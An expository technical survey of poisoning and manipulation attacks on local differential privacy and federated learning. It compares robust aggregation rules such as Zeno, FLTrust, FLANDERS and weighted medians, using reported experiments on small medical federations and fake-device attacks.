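Local differential privacy protects people who do not trust the server. Each person's device randomises their answer before sending it, so no single report reveals much. The server corrects for the known amount of randomness when it estimates the total.

This correction also magnifies lies. Suppose 1,000 people answer yes or no, and each device sends the true answer with 55% probability and the opposite answer otherwise. If everyone's true answer is no, about 45% of the reports are yes. The server subtracts 0.45 from the share of yes reports and divides the result by 0.1, which gives an estimate of about zero. Each yes then counts as 5.5 people and each no as −4.5, and for honest people these errors cancel out on average.

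A dishonest person skips the randomisation and always sends yes, which adds 5.5 to the total instead of 1. Twenty such people raise the estimated share of yes answers by 11 percentage points, compared with 2 points in a survey without randomisation. More privacy makes this worse, and if devices send the true answer with a probability of 51%, each false yes adds 25.5 to the total.

In *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) show that this weakness affects every such protocol in which people send their reports without further exchanges with the server. When privacy is strong or there are many possible answers, an attacker who controls a small fraction of the participants can completely hide how the honest answers are distributed. Protocols that are equally accurate with honest participants can differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation.

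Sorting the reports does not help in the yes-or-no example. A false yes is identical to the yes that 45% of honest devices send, so the server has no extreme values to trim. Cheu and colleagues recommend caution with local randomisation and point to cryptographic methods that let the participants compute a total together and add noise to it once, so the server does not need to magnify individual reports.

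## Experiments in which the server checks updates against its own data or past rounds

A server that can only compare sites with one another needs an honest majority, because it can't tell a colluding majority from an honest one. A server with its own labelled examples can instead run the competing models on them and keep the one with the lowest loss, no matter how many sites support another. Because the server computes this loss itself instead of relying on the sites' reports, a site can't misstate it.

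*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for why one honest site can be enough when the server has trusted data. Suppose that, for every model, the loss on the trusted data differs from the true loss by at most δ. The server adopts the returned model with the lowest loss on the trusted data. That loss is no higher than any honest model's, so the adopted model's true loss is at most 2δ higher than any honest model's, even if a dishonest site sent it.

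They say δ is of order 1/M for M trusted examples, under suitable assumptions. This looks too optimistic, because a fixed model's average loss over M random examples typically differs from the true value by order 1/√M.

### Scoring and weighting updates

*Zeno* (2018), by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, proposes a filter of this kind. In each round, the server

1. draws a small sample of its own data;
2. gives each gradient u the score ℓ(w) − ℓ(w − ηu) − ρ‖u‖², where w is the current model, ℓ the loss on the sample, η the step size and ρ a small constant;
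3. drops the b gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

Zeno scores each gradient by how much a step along it lowers the loss, minus a penalty for the gradient's length. It doesn't need a majority of sites to be honest, but the server has to choose b, the number of gradients to drop. With 20 sites and b = 12, the server averages eight gradients. If 14 sites are Byzantine, at least two of those eight are false.

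*Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in Zeno's convergence proof. The proof treats the loss on the server's sample after each step as an unbiased estimate of the true loss. But the server has used that sample to choose the step, so the new model's loss on it tends to be lower than the true loss. The error bound for *Bant*'s own method includes an extra term for the limited size of the trusted set.

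*FLTrust* (2020), by Cao, Fang and co-authors, weights updates by direction. The server trains on a small clean dataset to get an update g₀ of its own. It then

1. gives each site a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between the site's update and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative;
2. rescales every update to the length of g₀;
3. averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

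Suppose g₀ is (1, 0), two honest sites send (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), and three dishonest sites each send (−10, 0). The honest sites get trust scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the dishonest sites get zero, and the combined update is (0.71, 0). The coordinate-wise median of the five updates would be (−10, 0).

The dishonest majority can still deflect the result. If all three send a vector at 45 degrees to g₀, each gets a trust score of 0.71, and the combined update points 31 degrees away from g₀. The combined update can never point 90 degrees or more away, because every update with a positive weight has a positive component along g₀.

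In tests on six datasets, *FLTrust* reports models as accurate as those trained by plain averaging without an attack, even when a large fraction of sites were malicious and adapted their attack to the aggregation rule.

### Sorting sites by their loss on trusted data

Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues also avoid choosing b. The server computes the trusted loss of every returned model and uses k-means to divide the losses into two groups, with the lowest and highest losses as the initial centers. It then averages the models in the low-loss group.

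The experiment used ten sites that held equal random shares of the training images. Five attacked from round 15 of 50 onwards, using wrong labels, reversed signs or noise. With clustering, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 during the attack was 64.9% to 65.5%, compared with 67.0% without an attack. It stayed above 98% on MNIST and above 88% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Accuracy with the mean, the trimmed mean or the median never exceeded 42%. Multi-Krum, which was given the true number of attackers, did about as well as clustering in most cases, but its accuracy fell to 43% on Fashion-MNIST and 50% on MNIST when the attackers used wrong labels.

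The trusted set came from the test images and was large. On CIFAR-10 it had 5,000 images, as many as each site had for training.

Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, replace the two groups with a ranking. The server starts with the model that has the lowest trusted loss, then keeps adding the next-best model to the average as long as each addition lowers the average's trusted loss. They again used ten sites and 5,000 trusted images, but gave the sites different mixes of classes. The table shows FedGreed's average accuracy, in per cent, after the attack began in round 10.

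| Images | Differences between sites | No attack | Five of ten false: wrong labels | Five: noise | Eight of ten false: wrong labels | Eight: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mild | 98.2 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| MNIST | Strong | 97.8 | 94.2 | 93.6 | 67.9 | 14.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mild | 88.8 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Strong | 82.4 | 72.4 | 11.7 | 52.3 | 11.3 |
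| CIFAR-10 | Mild | 65.3 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 52.5 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Strong | 49.9 | 37.6 | 10.1 | 17.4 | 10.2 |

When differences between sites were mild, FedGreed usually kept most of its accuracy, even with eight of the ten sites Byzantine. Noise often made it fail when the differences were strong, and a minority of attackers could be enough. On Fashion-MNIST, three noisy sites reduced its accuracy to 19.4%, while Multi-Krum reached 79.8% and the median 64.8% without any trusted data.

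The paper describes this weakness as rare, but with strong differences and noise, accuracy was below 20% in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and number of attackers. It explains that an honest site with very unusual data makes little progress on the trusted loss, so a false model can rank above it. For example, a model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has an average log loss of 2.3. An honest site that has seen only two classes may return a model that is confidently wrong about the other eight, so its loss can be much higher. Averaging several such models might give a good one, but the server ranks each model separately before averaging.

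### Training on the server's data as well

Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, use the server's data both to filter updates and to train. In each round, the server

1. scores every update with an approximation of Zeno's formula and drops the half with the lowest scores;
2. takes the geometric median of the remaining updates;
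3. shortens the result if it exceeds a fixed length;
4. trains the new model briefly on its own data, with a weight γ that controls how strongly these data count.

The experiments simulated 450 sites with handwritten letters and digits in 45 classes (EMNIST) and 1,000 sites with CIFAR-10 photographs. The server sampled 20 sites per round. Half of the Byzantine sites reversed their updates, and the other half trained on wrong labels.

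The trusted sets had only 900 images each and did not match the sites' data. For EMNIST, Mai and colleagues generated characters in a cursive computer font. For CIFAR-10, they used photographs from another collection that lacked CIFAR-10's frog class. Training on the server's images alone reached at most about 22% accuracy, so it could not have replaced federated training.

The table gives final accuracy, in per cent, for the more unequal of two data splits. γ was 0.1 wherever the server trained.

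| Method | EMNIST: no false sites | 30% false | 60% false | CIFAR-10: no false sites | 30% false | 60% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 85.0 | 81.5 | 4.8 | 71.4 | 61.4 | 11.8 |
| With filter | 84.1 | 67.1 | 2.2 | 67.4 | 52.0 | 11.8 |
| With server training | 84.9 | 81.7 | 7.8 | 71.1 | 61.5 | 12.6 |
| With both | 83.5 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 67.8 | 64.7 | 44.6 |

When 60% of the sites were Byzantine, the filter and server training together raised accuracy on EMNIST from 5% to 77%, though neither helped much alone. At that rate, a typical sample of 20 sites has eight honest ones. A perfect filter that keeps ten updates would keep all eight honest updates and two false ones, which would give the geometric median the honest majority it needs. But about 12% of samples have fewer than six honest sites, so even a perfect filter could not produce an honest majority. The limit on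 update length reduces the damage in those rounds, and training on clean data can repair some of it.

When 30% of the sites were Byzantine, keeping the filter but replacing the geometric median with plain averaging also reduced accuracy on the less unequal division of CIFAR-10, from 57% to between 11% and 12%. Mai and colleagues have not yet proved a guarantee for the full method, and neither of their attacks was designed to exploit the server's data.

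### When the trusted data are few, unrepresentative or corrupted

A small trusted set can miss whole groups of cases. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a random set of 100 records has a 37% chance of containing no case. If the set contains no case, the server can't use it to detect an update that makes the model stop recognising the disease. An honest hospital that specialises in the disease may also appear to contribute nothing, so the server may discard its updates.

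Molodtsov and colleagues tested their method, Bant, in a federation of five hospitals with between 10,000 and 20,000 heart recordings each. The server's trusted set was 100 recordings from an outside public collection. Bant weights each hospital's gradient by how much it lowers the loss on the trusted set, blends this weight with the hospital's earlier one, and ignores any gradient that raises the loss. The F1 score is 1 when a model makes no errors and low when it misses many cases or raises many false alarms. For detecting atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, Bant's F1 score was 0.83 without an attack and between 0.68 and 0.81 under four attacks. The score was lowest when four of the five hospitals were dishonest.

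FLTrust scored 0.75 with wrong labels at three hospitals but only 0.12 to 0.17 under the other attacks, and Zeno did not exceed 0.11 under any of them. These results conflict with the robustness that *FLTrust* reports. Molodtsov and colleagues say that FLTrust relies on an honest majority, but it also failed when only two of the five hospitals sent small shifts. The outside recordings may have given it a poor reference direction, or its settings may not have suited the task. As in earlier comparisons, the researchers were testing their own method against competitors.

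Server data with a different distribution can also lower accuracy when every site is honest. In a variant of their method, Mai and colleagues dropped updates that pointed more than 90 degrees away from the direction that lowers the server's loss. On the less uneven split of EMNIST, with no attackers, accuracy with this filter fell from 84.1% to 61.1% when they raised γ from 0 to 1. The model had settled on parameters that suited the server's images, and the filter rejected the honest updates that would have moved it away from them.

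More trusted data do not remove this problem if they come from the wrong population. In the bound that Molodtsov and colleagues prove for Bant, one error shrinks as the trusted set grows, but a second depends on how much honest sites' gradients differ and remains however large the set is.

All these methods assume that nobody has tampered with the trusted data, and none of the four studies from 2025 and 2026 reports a test in which an attacker had corrupted it. In the FLTrust example, if an attacker changes the server's data so that g₀ becomes (−1, 0), both honest sites get a trust score of zero, the three dishonest sites get a score of one, and the combined update is (−1, 0). The attacker then controls training through one dataset. Mai and colleagues suggest collecting server data from test clients or beta users, but an attacker could be among them.

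A representative trusted set must also include examples from every site's population. Molodtsov and colleagues object that this is unrealistic and undermines the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide. Public or synthetic examples avoid the problem, but they are less likely to represent the sites' patients or users. A server that has plenty of representative data may gain little from the federation.

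### Comparing each site with its own past

A server without trusted data can look for sudden changes in what each site sends. In *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023) propose FLANDERS, which rests on the idea that honest training follows a more predictable path than an attack. The server arranges the sites' models as the columns of a matrix Θ and predicts the next matrix from the last one,

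predicted Θₜ = A Θₜ₋₁ B.

The matrix A describes how parameters affect one another, and B does the same for sites. The server estimates both from recent rounds, measures the squared distance between each site's actual and predicted model, and keeps the k models closest to their predictions. It replaces the rejected models before updating A and B, so that an attacker can't gradually make false models look normal. To limit computation, it can track a random sample of 500 parameters.

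The main experiments used 100 sites with unequal data. All of them took part in every round, and 20%, 60% or 80% were Byzantine. When 60% or 80% were Byzantine, FLANDERS identified every false model under all four attacks. At 80%, when the server used plain averaging on the remaining models, accuracy on MNIST was 75% to 84%, compared with 11% to 21% without the filter. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the filter was 32% to 33%, close to the 35% that plain averaging reached without an attack.

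The filter sometimes did worse when there were fewer attackers. With 20% Byzantine sites and an attack optimised to do the most damage, only 13% of the models it rejected on MNIST were false, compared with the 20% expected from rejecting models at random.

Gabrielli and colleagues say FLANDERS works even when the number of malicious sites is unknown. In these experiments, however, they set k, the number of models the server keeps, to the true number of honest sites. If the server had kept 50 models when only 20 sites were honest, at least 30 would have been false. The attacker also chose a new random set of sites in each round, so many malicious sites had just behaved honestly, and their abrupt switch favored a method that detects sudden changes.

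An attacker can instead run the same prediction and send the result. Gabrielli and colleagues tested this with 20 sites, five of them malicious. When the attackers did not know which parameters the server was tracking, FLANDERS combined with Multi-Krum reached 90% on MNIST, compared with 87% for Multi-Krum alone. When they did know, the combination reached only 73%, compared with 86% for Multi-Krum alone. The false models matched the predictions so well that the filter probably kept them and dropped honest ones.

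In the first round of FLANDERS, the server has no history to check updates against. Gabrielli and colleagues recommend using a robust rule such as Krum for that round, which means it still requires an honest majority. If a site has no recent model, the server measures the distance from the current shared model instead. Most phones in a large federation would fall into this group, so the method is better suited to institutions that take part in every round.

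### Keeping several candidate models

*LiD-FL* (2024) applies list-decodable learning to federated training. The server produces a list of models without trying to decide which group is honest. At least one model is guaranteed to be acceptable, even if most sites are Byzantine.

Suppose only four of 20 sites are honest. The other 16 can form four groups of four, each sending updates that would be honest for a different task. Without outside information, the server cannot tell which of the five groups is honest, so a list with fewer than five models might leave out the right one. More generally, if a share γ of the data is valid (not the γ used as a weight in server training), the list may need about 1/γ models. The usual guarantee allows a list length polynomial in 1/γ, which can exceed this minimum.

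Somebody still has to choose a model from the list, using information that the attackers don't control. This choice requires much less data than checking every update. With 100 independent trusted examples, the standard error of a model's measured accuracy is at most five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a model with 90% accuracy from one with 60%. Each honest hospital could also test the models on its own records and use the best one, without sending any records to the server.

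The server must still assume a minimum value for γ, because the guarantee does not hold if the list is too short. The honest sites must also be similar enough for one model to serve them all. If the four honest hospitals treat very different patients, a model that is acceptable on average may perform poorly for one of them.

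## Experiments on small federations of unequal sites

Most of the experiments so far used simulated sites of similar size, often 20 or more. Hospital federations have fewer and less equal sites. In a preprint of November 2026, Malkani tested eight rules on three medical datasets that keep their original divisions by hospital, region or centre. The datasets come from *FLamby*, a benchmark collection by Ogier du Terrail, Ayed and colleagues (2022).

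| Dataset | Sites | Largest site (training cases) | Its share of the data | Smallest site (training cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland (199) | 40.9% | Switzerland (30) |
| Breast cancer survival | 6 regions | US Northeast (248) | 28.6% | Canada (40) |
| Skin images | 6 centres | Centre 0 (9,930) | 53.4% | Centre 5 (351) |

The heart disease task is scored by ordinary accuracy. The skin image task is scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each type of lesion. The breast cancer task is scored by the C-index, the percentage of comparable pairs of patients whose survival order the model predicts correctly.

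The eight rules were the plain mean, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the geometric median and centred clipping. Malkani ran each rule both unweighted and weighted by sample count. Every site and every pair of sites took a turn as the attacker, because with randomly picked attackers, the effect of a hospital's identity could not have been separated from chance. The study included 54,214 training runs, with 20 repetitions of most settings.

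### What four or six sites rule out

Krum and Multi-Krum need at least five sites to tolerate one attacker, and Bulyan needs seven. Four hospitals are therefore too few for any of the three rules, and six are too few for Bulyan. Against two attackers, Krum and Multi-Krum need seven sites, so six are too few for them as well. With two attackers among four hospitals, the honest sites are not a majority, and no rule has a guarantee.

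Some of the remaining rules are identical when there are few sites. With four sites, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest value of each entry and averages the middle two, which is also how the median is computed. The two rules gave the same result in all 500 runs that Malkani compared. They are also identical with six sites if the server trims two values from each end. Bucketing doesn't help with four sites, because pairing them leaves only two averages, and a single attacker controls one of them.

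Maric and Abbas note that these conditions can also fail when sites are absent. A federation of six hospitals meets Krum's requirement for tolerating one attacker, but if two hospitals miss a round, the remaining four do not.

### When one hospital holds more than half the data

A site with more than half the total weight determines the weighted median, however many other sites there are. To compute this median, the server sorts the values for a parameter and adds up the sites' weights in that order until the total reaches one half. In the skin-image federation, centre 0 has 53.4% of the weight and the other five centres together have 46.6%, so the weighted median is always centre 0's value. For example, if the other five all send values between 0 and 1 and centre 0 sends 7, the total reaches one half only when the server adds centre 0's weight, and the weighted median is 7.

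The weighted geometric median has the same problem. Each site pulls the result towards its own update with a strength equal to its weight. Centre 0 has a weight of 0.534 and the other five sites have a combined weight of 0.466, so they can't move the result away from centre 0's update even if they all pull in the same direction. Under either rule, the federation trains on centre 0's data alone, even when every site is honest.

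Weighted centred clipping still uses all six centres when they are honest, because it averages updates within the clipping radius. But if centre 0 sends a distant false update, that update pulls the result harder than the five honest centres combined, and the result moves closer to it with every pass.

A site can also end up with more than half the data when another site leaves. None of the four heart-disease hospitals has half the data when all take part, but without Cleveland, Hungary has 59.9%, and without Hungary, Cleveland has 63.4%. A server that uses weighted medians would have to recheck the shares every round. The shares are only as reliable as the sample counts that sites report, which Malkani assumes are true.

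### Separating lost data from attack damage

When a large hospital turns dishonest, the federation receives false updates and also loses the hospital's honest ones. Comparing accuracy before and after the attack mixes the two losses. Malkani separates them with a control run that leaves the hospital out altogether:

change from missing data = score without the hospital − score with every hospital honest

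change from the attack = score under attack − score without the hospital.

The two changes add up to the total drop. In the control run, the excluded hospital does not train but still draws its random numbers, so the other hospitals process the same batches of patients in the same order in all three runs. The exception is the attack that sends random noise, which uses up some of the same random numbers.

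The table shows both changes, in points, when the largest site attacks, averaged over several attacks but excluding small shifts. Malkani built the shifted updates from a mean that included the attacker's own honest update, so those attacks restored part of what the control had removed.

| Rule | Heart: missing data | Heart: attack | Breast cancer: missing data | Breast cancer: attack | Skin: missing data | Skin: attack |
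|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −8.2 | −7.2 | −3.8 | −18.8 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Plain mean, weighted | −1.9 | −15.7 | −3.5 | −25.8 | −15.9 | −17.6 |
| Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Median, weighted | −4.5 | −4.3 | −4.7 | −7.9 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Geometric median | −15.0 | −1.4 | −6.2 | −6.9 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Geometric median, weighted | −5.3 | −9.0 | −2.5 | −14.5 | −14.6 | −19.5 |
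| Centred clipping | −19.0 | −1.2 | −3.7 | −8.7 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
| Centred clipping, weighted | −3.1 | −11.1 | −3.5 | −14.1 | −15.6 | −16.1 |
| Trimmed mean | −19.1 | +0.3 | −2.6 | −4.7 | −9.1 | −2.3 |
| Trimmed mean, weighted | −20.6 | +6.0 | −1.8 | −6.9 | −12.1 | −3.0 |

On the skin images, the unweighted versions of the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because centre 0's data were missing, and only 2.3 to 3.8 points because of its false updates. Without the control, these rules would seem to have failed against the attack. The weighted versions of the median, geometric median and centred clipping lost 16.1 to 25.1 points to the attack itself. The weighted median and weighted geometric median did worse than the weighted mean, which has no defence. Accuracy with the weighted median fell to about 12%, close to random guessing.

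The weighted trimmed mean lost only 3.0 points to the attack because it drops extreme values by counting sites before it applies the weights. Weighted Multi-Krum works in the same order and lost 1.7 points.

For breast cancer, no region has close to half the weight, and the others can largely make up for the Northeast's absence. The attack caused most of the drop, and the robust rules prevented much of it. Weighting still made the attack more damaging for every robust rule that used it, by 2.2 to 7.6 points.

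The "missing data" figures also include the effect of having fewer sites. Leaving out Cleveland lowered the plain mean's score by 8.2 points and the median's by 19.1, although both lost the same 199 patients. With four sites, the median averages the middle two values for each parameter, and with three it keeps only the middle one, so the control changes how the rule works as well as the data it uses. This probably also explains why the weighted trimmed mean scored 6.0 points higher under attack than without Cleveland. The control does show that Cleveland's false updates did little more harm than its absence, but it doesn't show that the median works well without Cleveland.

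When results were averaged over every possible single attacker, the robust rules did not help on the heart data. The unweighted plain mean ended at 64.3%, and the unweighted robust rules ended between 64.1% and 65.0%. On the other two datasets, the robust rules reduced the average loss considerably, for example from 9.4 points to between 2.2 and 5.5 on the skin images.

### Why a standard attack disappears at this size

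Baruch and colleagues' formula calculates z, the size of a small shift in standard deviations, from the number of honest sites that must lie beyond the false value for the attackers to control a median. With 24 attackers among 50 sites, that number is only two, so z can be large.

One attacker among six sites needs three of the five honest sites to lie beyond its value, and one among four needs two of the three. Both are more than half, but in a normal distribution less than half the values lie beyond any point above the mean. The formula therefore gives z = 0, and the attacker sends the exact mean of the updates, which is not an attack. A benchmark that used the formula without checking z would make every rule look like a perfect defence.

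Malkani excluded these runs from the averages and added a version with z fixed at 1. On the heart data, this version was the mildest attack on average, but it caused large losses at individual hospitals under some rules. Without weights, the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points with the median and 8.6 with the geometric median, compared with 0.3 with the plain mean. Most of these losses would not show up in an average over all patients.

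### Other evidence from small federations

The damage Malkani measured may understate what a determined attacker could do, because the study did not include attacks such as Min-Max. *FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) tested Min-Max on the same six skin-image centres, with two of them dishonest. It also fine-tuned a whole image network, while Malkani trained only a linear classifier on fixed features. Across *FedSECA*'s three datasets, most of the existing rules failed from the first rounds under Min-Max, strongly scaled updates and the attack by Fang and co-authors.

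Benjamin and colleagues' own rule, FedSECA, takes a vote on the sign of each entry and averages only the values that agree with the winning sign. It resisted all the attacks on two of the datasets. On the skin images, it did better on average than the other rules but was less accurate than plain averaging. They suggest that it discards small gradients needed to tell similar lesions apart. They gave all centres equal weight because dishonest sites can misstate their sample counts, so they did not test control by data share.

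In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) report results that seem to contradict the rule against using Krum with four sites. They trained a model to predict engine failure across four sites, each with 50 simulated engines. When two sites multiplied their updates by −10, the trimmed mean and the median did as badly as no defence, and Krum was the only rule tested that withstood the attack.

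Krum's success here probably depended on how the two sites attacked. With four sites and an assumed f of 1, Krum scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbour. Each attacker scaled its own honest update, which also made the distance between the two false updates ten times larger, so the two honest updates were much closer together. If the attackers had sent identical updates, the distance between them would have been zero and Krum would have chosen one of them.

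Experiments with no attacker also support the claim that losing a site's data harms the model. Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2026), in *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality*, studied federations of four to eight sites in which one site dropped out for most of the training. Model quality fell most when sites had very different data, especially when the missing site was the only one with a certain class. The loss was small on one dataset in which each site was a real solar power station. Stricker and colleagues also found that testing the model only on the remaining sites made it look better than it was, so a fair comparison has to keep the missing site's test cases.

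Some studies with medical data simulate sites instead of using the data's natural divisions. In *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI*, Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues (2026) divided 436 brain scans among ten simulated sites, about 44 each. They say their method needs validation on larger groups of real sites before anyone can claim it is ready for clinical use.

### Which honest hospitals lose influence

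A robust rule can reduce an honest site's influence even when nobody attacks. Malkani measured this by dividing a site's actual share of the combined update by its nominal share, so a value of 1 means the site has as much influence as it would in a mean.

On the heart data, the unweighted rules reduced the influence of the smallest hospital, Switzerland, to between 0.49 and 0.66. On the skin images, they reduced the largest centre's influence to 0.48 with the median and 0.43 with the geometric median, while the smallest centre's rose to about 1.6. The sites that lost influence tended to be those whose updates lay farthest from the rest, whether they were small or large.

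Krum's selections were more extreme because it keeps only one update. On the breast cancer data, it selected Canada, which had 40 patients, 4.4 times as often as it would have if all sites were selected equally. Its C-index was 69.0, compared with 82.0 for the plain mean, and its accuracy on the skin images was 23.2%, compared with 49.6%.

Shifting influence towards a small site can benefit its patients at the expense of others. The smallest skin-image centre's accuracy rose from 76.6% with the plain mean to 91.3% with the geometric median, but accuracy over all centres fell from 49.6% to 44.2%. A site that loses influence does not always get worse predictions. On the heart data, accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 69.8% with the unweighted median and 66.6% with the unweighted mean. It fell to 58.8% with the weighted median, which gave Switzerland no influence.

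The weighted median did the most harm where one centre controlled it. Accuracy at centre 1, the second largest skin-image centre, was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under the weighted mean. The five smaller centres had almost no reason to stay in a federation that used this median, since leaving would have lowered accuracy on their own patients by at most 0.7 points. Under other rules, a centre could lose up to 42 points by leaving.

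Malkani recommends unweighted centred clipping as the best compromise. Without attackers, it came within 0.2 points of the unweighted mean on the breast cancer and skin data and beat it by 2.5 points on the heart data. But ordinary federated averaging, which is weighted, reached 54.8% on the skin images, 5.4 points more than unweighted centred clipping. Weighted Multi-Krum reached 52.7% but gave centre 3 no influence.

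Small differences between these rules may not hold for other patients. The heart data have only 254 test patients, so an accuracy of 73% has a standard error of almost three percentage points, and only 16 of those patients are in Switzerland. The breast cancer test sets contain 32 deaths, one of them in Canada. Repeating the training 20 times reduces the effect of chance in training, but not the uncertainty from having so few test patients. All the models were linear or nearly linear, and the rules could rank differently with deeper networks.

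### How filters exclude unusual sites

In *PVBRF-ID* (October 2026), Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues measured how often filters reject honest sites outright. Ten simulated oilfield sites trained a detector that sorts network traffic into normal traffic and 14 kinds of attack. The server computed its own update from 1,500 labelled records. It accepted a site's update if the update's length was at most a fixed multiple of the length of the server's and its direction was not too different from the server's.

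Aljumaily and colleagues ranked the sites by how much their mix of traffic differed from the server's records. The table gives the results when every site was honest. The F1 score is an average over all 15 classes.

| Filter | Honest updates rejected | Most typical third accepted | Most atypical third accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length up to 1.5 times the server's | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% | 0.688 |
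| Up to 2.5 times | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% | 0.703 |
| Up to 3.5 times | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.708 |
| Multi-Krum, assumed f = 3 | 30.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% | 0.690 |

Multi-Krum rejected 30% of updates because it was set to drop three of the ten in every round. Random selection would have accepted 70% of each group's updates, but Multi-Krum mostly dropped those from the atypical sites, which see the rare kinds of attack that the others need to learn about. An operator could easily miss this, since the overall F1 was only slightly below plain averaging's 0.706.

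A suitable length limit is hard to set in advance because one based on a short trial can turn out too tight. In six early rounds of one run, no honest update was longer than 2.07 times the server's, yet a limit of 2.5 rejected 9.2% of honest updates over full training. Honest updates may grow longer relative to the server's as training goes on, or the other runs may have included more unusual sites.

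A looser limit also gives attackers more room to manipulate their updates. With a limit of 3.5 and three attackers who kept just inside it, F1 fell to 0.571, compared with 0.693 for Multi-Krum. Capping the length of every accepted update at that of the server's own update raised F1 under this attack to 0.641 and lowered it by only 0.011 when nobody attacked. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that they designed this attack against their own filter, not Multi-Krum, so the comparison favours Multi-Krum.

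Attackers could also make the filter reject honest updates if the server compared updates with the previous combined update instead of its own data. In that setup, two attackers among the ten sites shifted that combined update so far that the server rejected 85% of honest updates, and F1 fell to 0.012.

Length limits cause particular trouble for methods that try to help sites where the model performs poorly. In one such method, each site multiplies its update by its loss. If two sites' updates start at the same length, a site with a loss of 2 sends an update four times as long as a site with a loss of 0.5. The server can't tell from the length alone whether an update is long because the model performs poorly at that site or because the site is cheating.

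*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also checks what an update is made of. The server holds 20 labelled examples of each class and computes the update that each class would produce. Whatever its length, an honest update should be roughly a sum of positive multiples of these class updates. The server first removes updates whose multiples are implausibly large, then those that fit such a sum worst. In simulations on four datasets with 100 honest sites, it rejected at most 9.7% of honest updates from sites with high losses. The guarantees assume that sites differ only in how common each class is, so they would not cover two hospitals whose scanners produce different images of the same disease.

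## Evidence from systems built for use: realistic attackers, hidden updates and added noise

Many of the attacks described so far require controlling a tenth to a half of the sites. *XFED* (2026) says that a successful attack on a real federation typically needs about 20%. That is one of five hospitals or 200,000 of a million phones, so the threat depends on how an attacker could gain control of that many.

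### Fake and compromised devices

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) divides earlier studies by how the attacker comes to control devices. In some, the attacker takes over real devices, for instance with malware, and controls less than 1% of all devices in the system. In others, the attacker registers fake devices, which can be emulators running on one computer, and controls more than 10%. The paper rules out the fake-device attack for large systems such as Gboard and Apple's Siri, relying on *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr, Kairouz and Ramage, 2021), which argues that attackers cannot add many fake devices to such systems. Applications built on third-party software may lack this protection.

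An attacker who controls less than 1% of devices has little opportunity to interfere. If 1% of devices are false and the server samples 25 per round, 78% of rounds contain no false device, and most of the others contain only one. This argument doesn't apply to small groups of hospitals, because although faking a hospital is hard, breaking into one may be enough for an attack.

Mozaffari and colleagues also estimate what fake participants cost. They assume that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked device, such as a traffic camera or a router, for $1, and that 1% of these devices run the application that takes part in the federation. A compromised participant with real data therefore costs $100, while a fake one costs $1 because the attacker can install the application on any hijacked device.

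They add a third, hybrid attack. The attacker compromises a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to the fake devices. The attacker then uses updates trained on these images to estimate honest updates, and shifts that estimate as far as the server's rule allows.

In the main experiment, each of 3,400 simulated devices held one person's handwritten letters and digits. The server sampled 25 devices per round for 1,000 rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent when about 20% of the devices were false.

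| False devices | Cost | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.5 | 87.5 | 84.3 |
| 850 fake | $850 | 78.0 | 86.6 | 78.5 |
| 4 compromised, 845 fake | $849 | 72.1 | 75.9 | 73.6 |
| 17 compromised, 829 fake | $1,700 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 73.1 |
| 680 compromised | $68,000 | 68.1 | 69.4 | 69.9 |

With the trimmed mean, 850 fake devices lowered accuracy by 9.5 points. Replacing a handful of them with four compromised devices increased the drop to 15.4 points, close to the 19.4 points from 680 compromised devices, which cost 80 times as much. The four compromised devices cost nothing extra, because an attacker who buys 849 devices should find about eight that already run the application.

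Multi-Krum lost less than one point to fake devices alone and 11.6 points to the hybrid attack, so a test with only fake devices would have made it look safe. However, the comparison changes two things at once, because the other attackers both have data and fit their updates to the server's rule. The purely fake devices have no data and pull the model towards a random one, which requires no knowledge of the rule.

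The attack's effect also depends heavily on the quality of the fake devices' data. In a test on CIFAR-10 with five compromised devices and 106 fake ones, Multi-Krum lost 47.8 points when the fake devices held generated images and 6.5 points when they held copies of the compromised devices' images. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that copies make the attacker's reference updates too similar. The attacker then probably underestimates how much honest updates vary and shifts its own updates too little.

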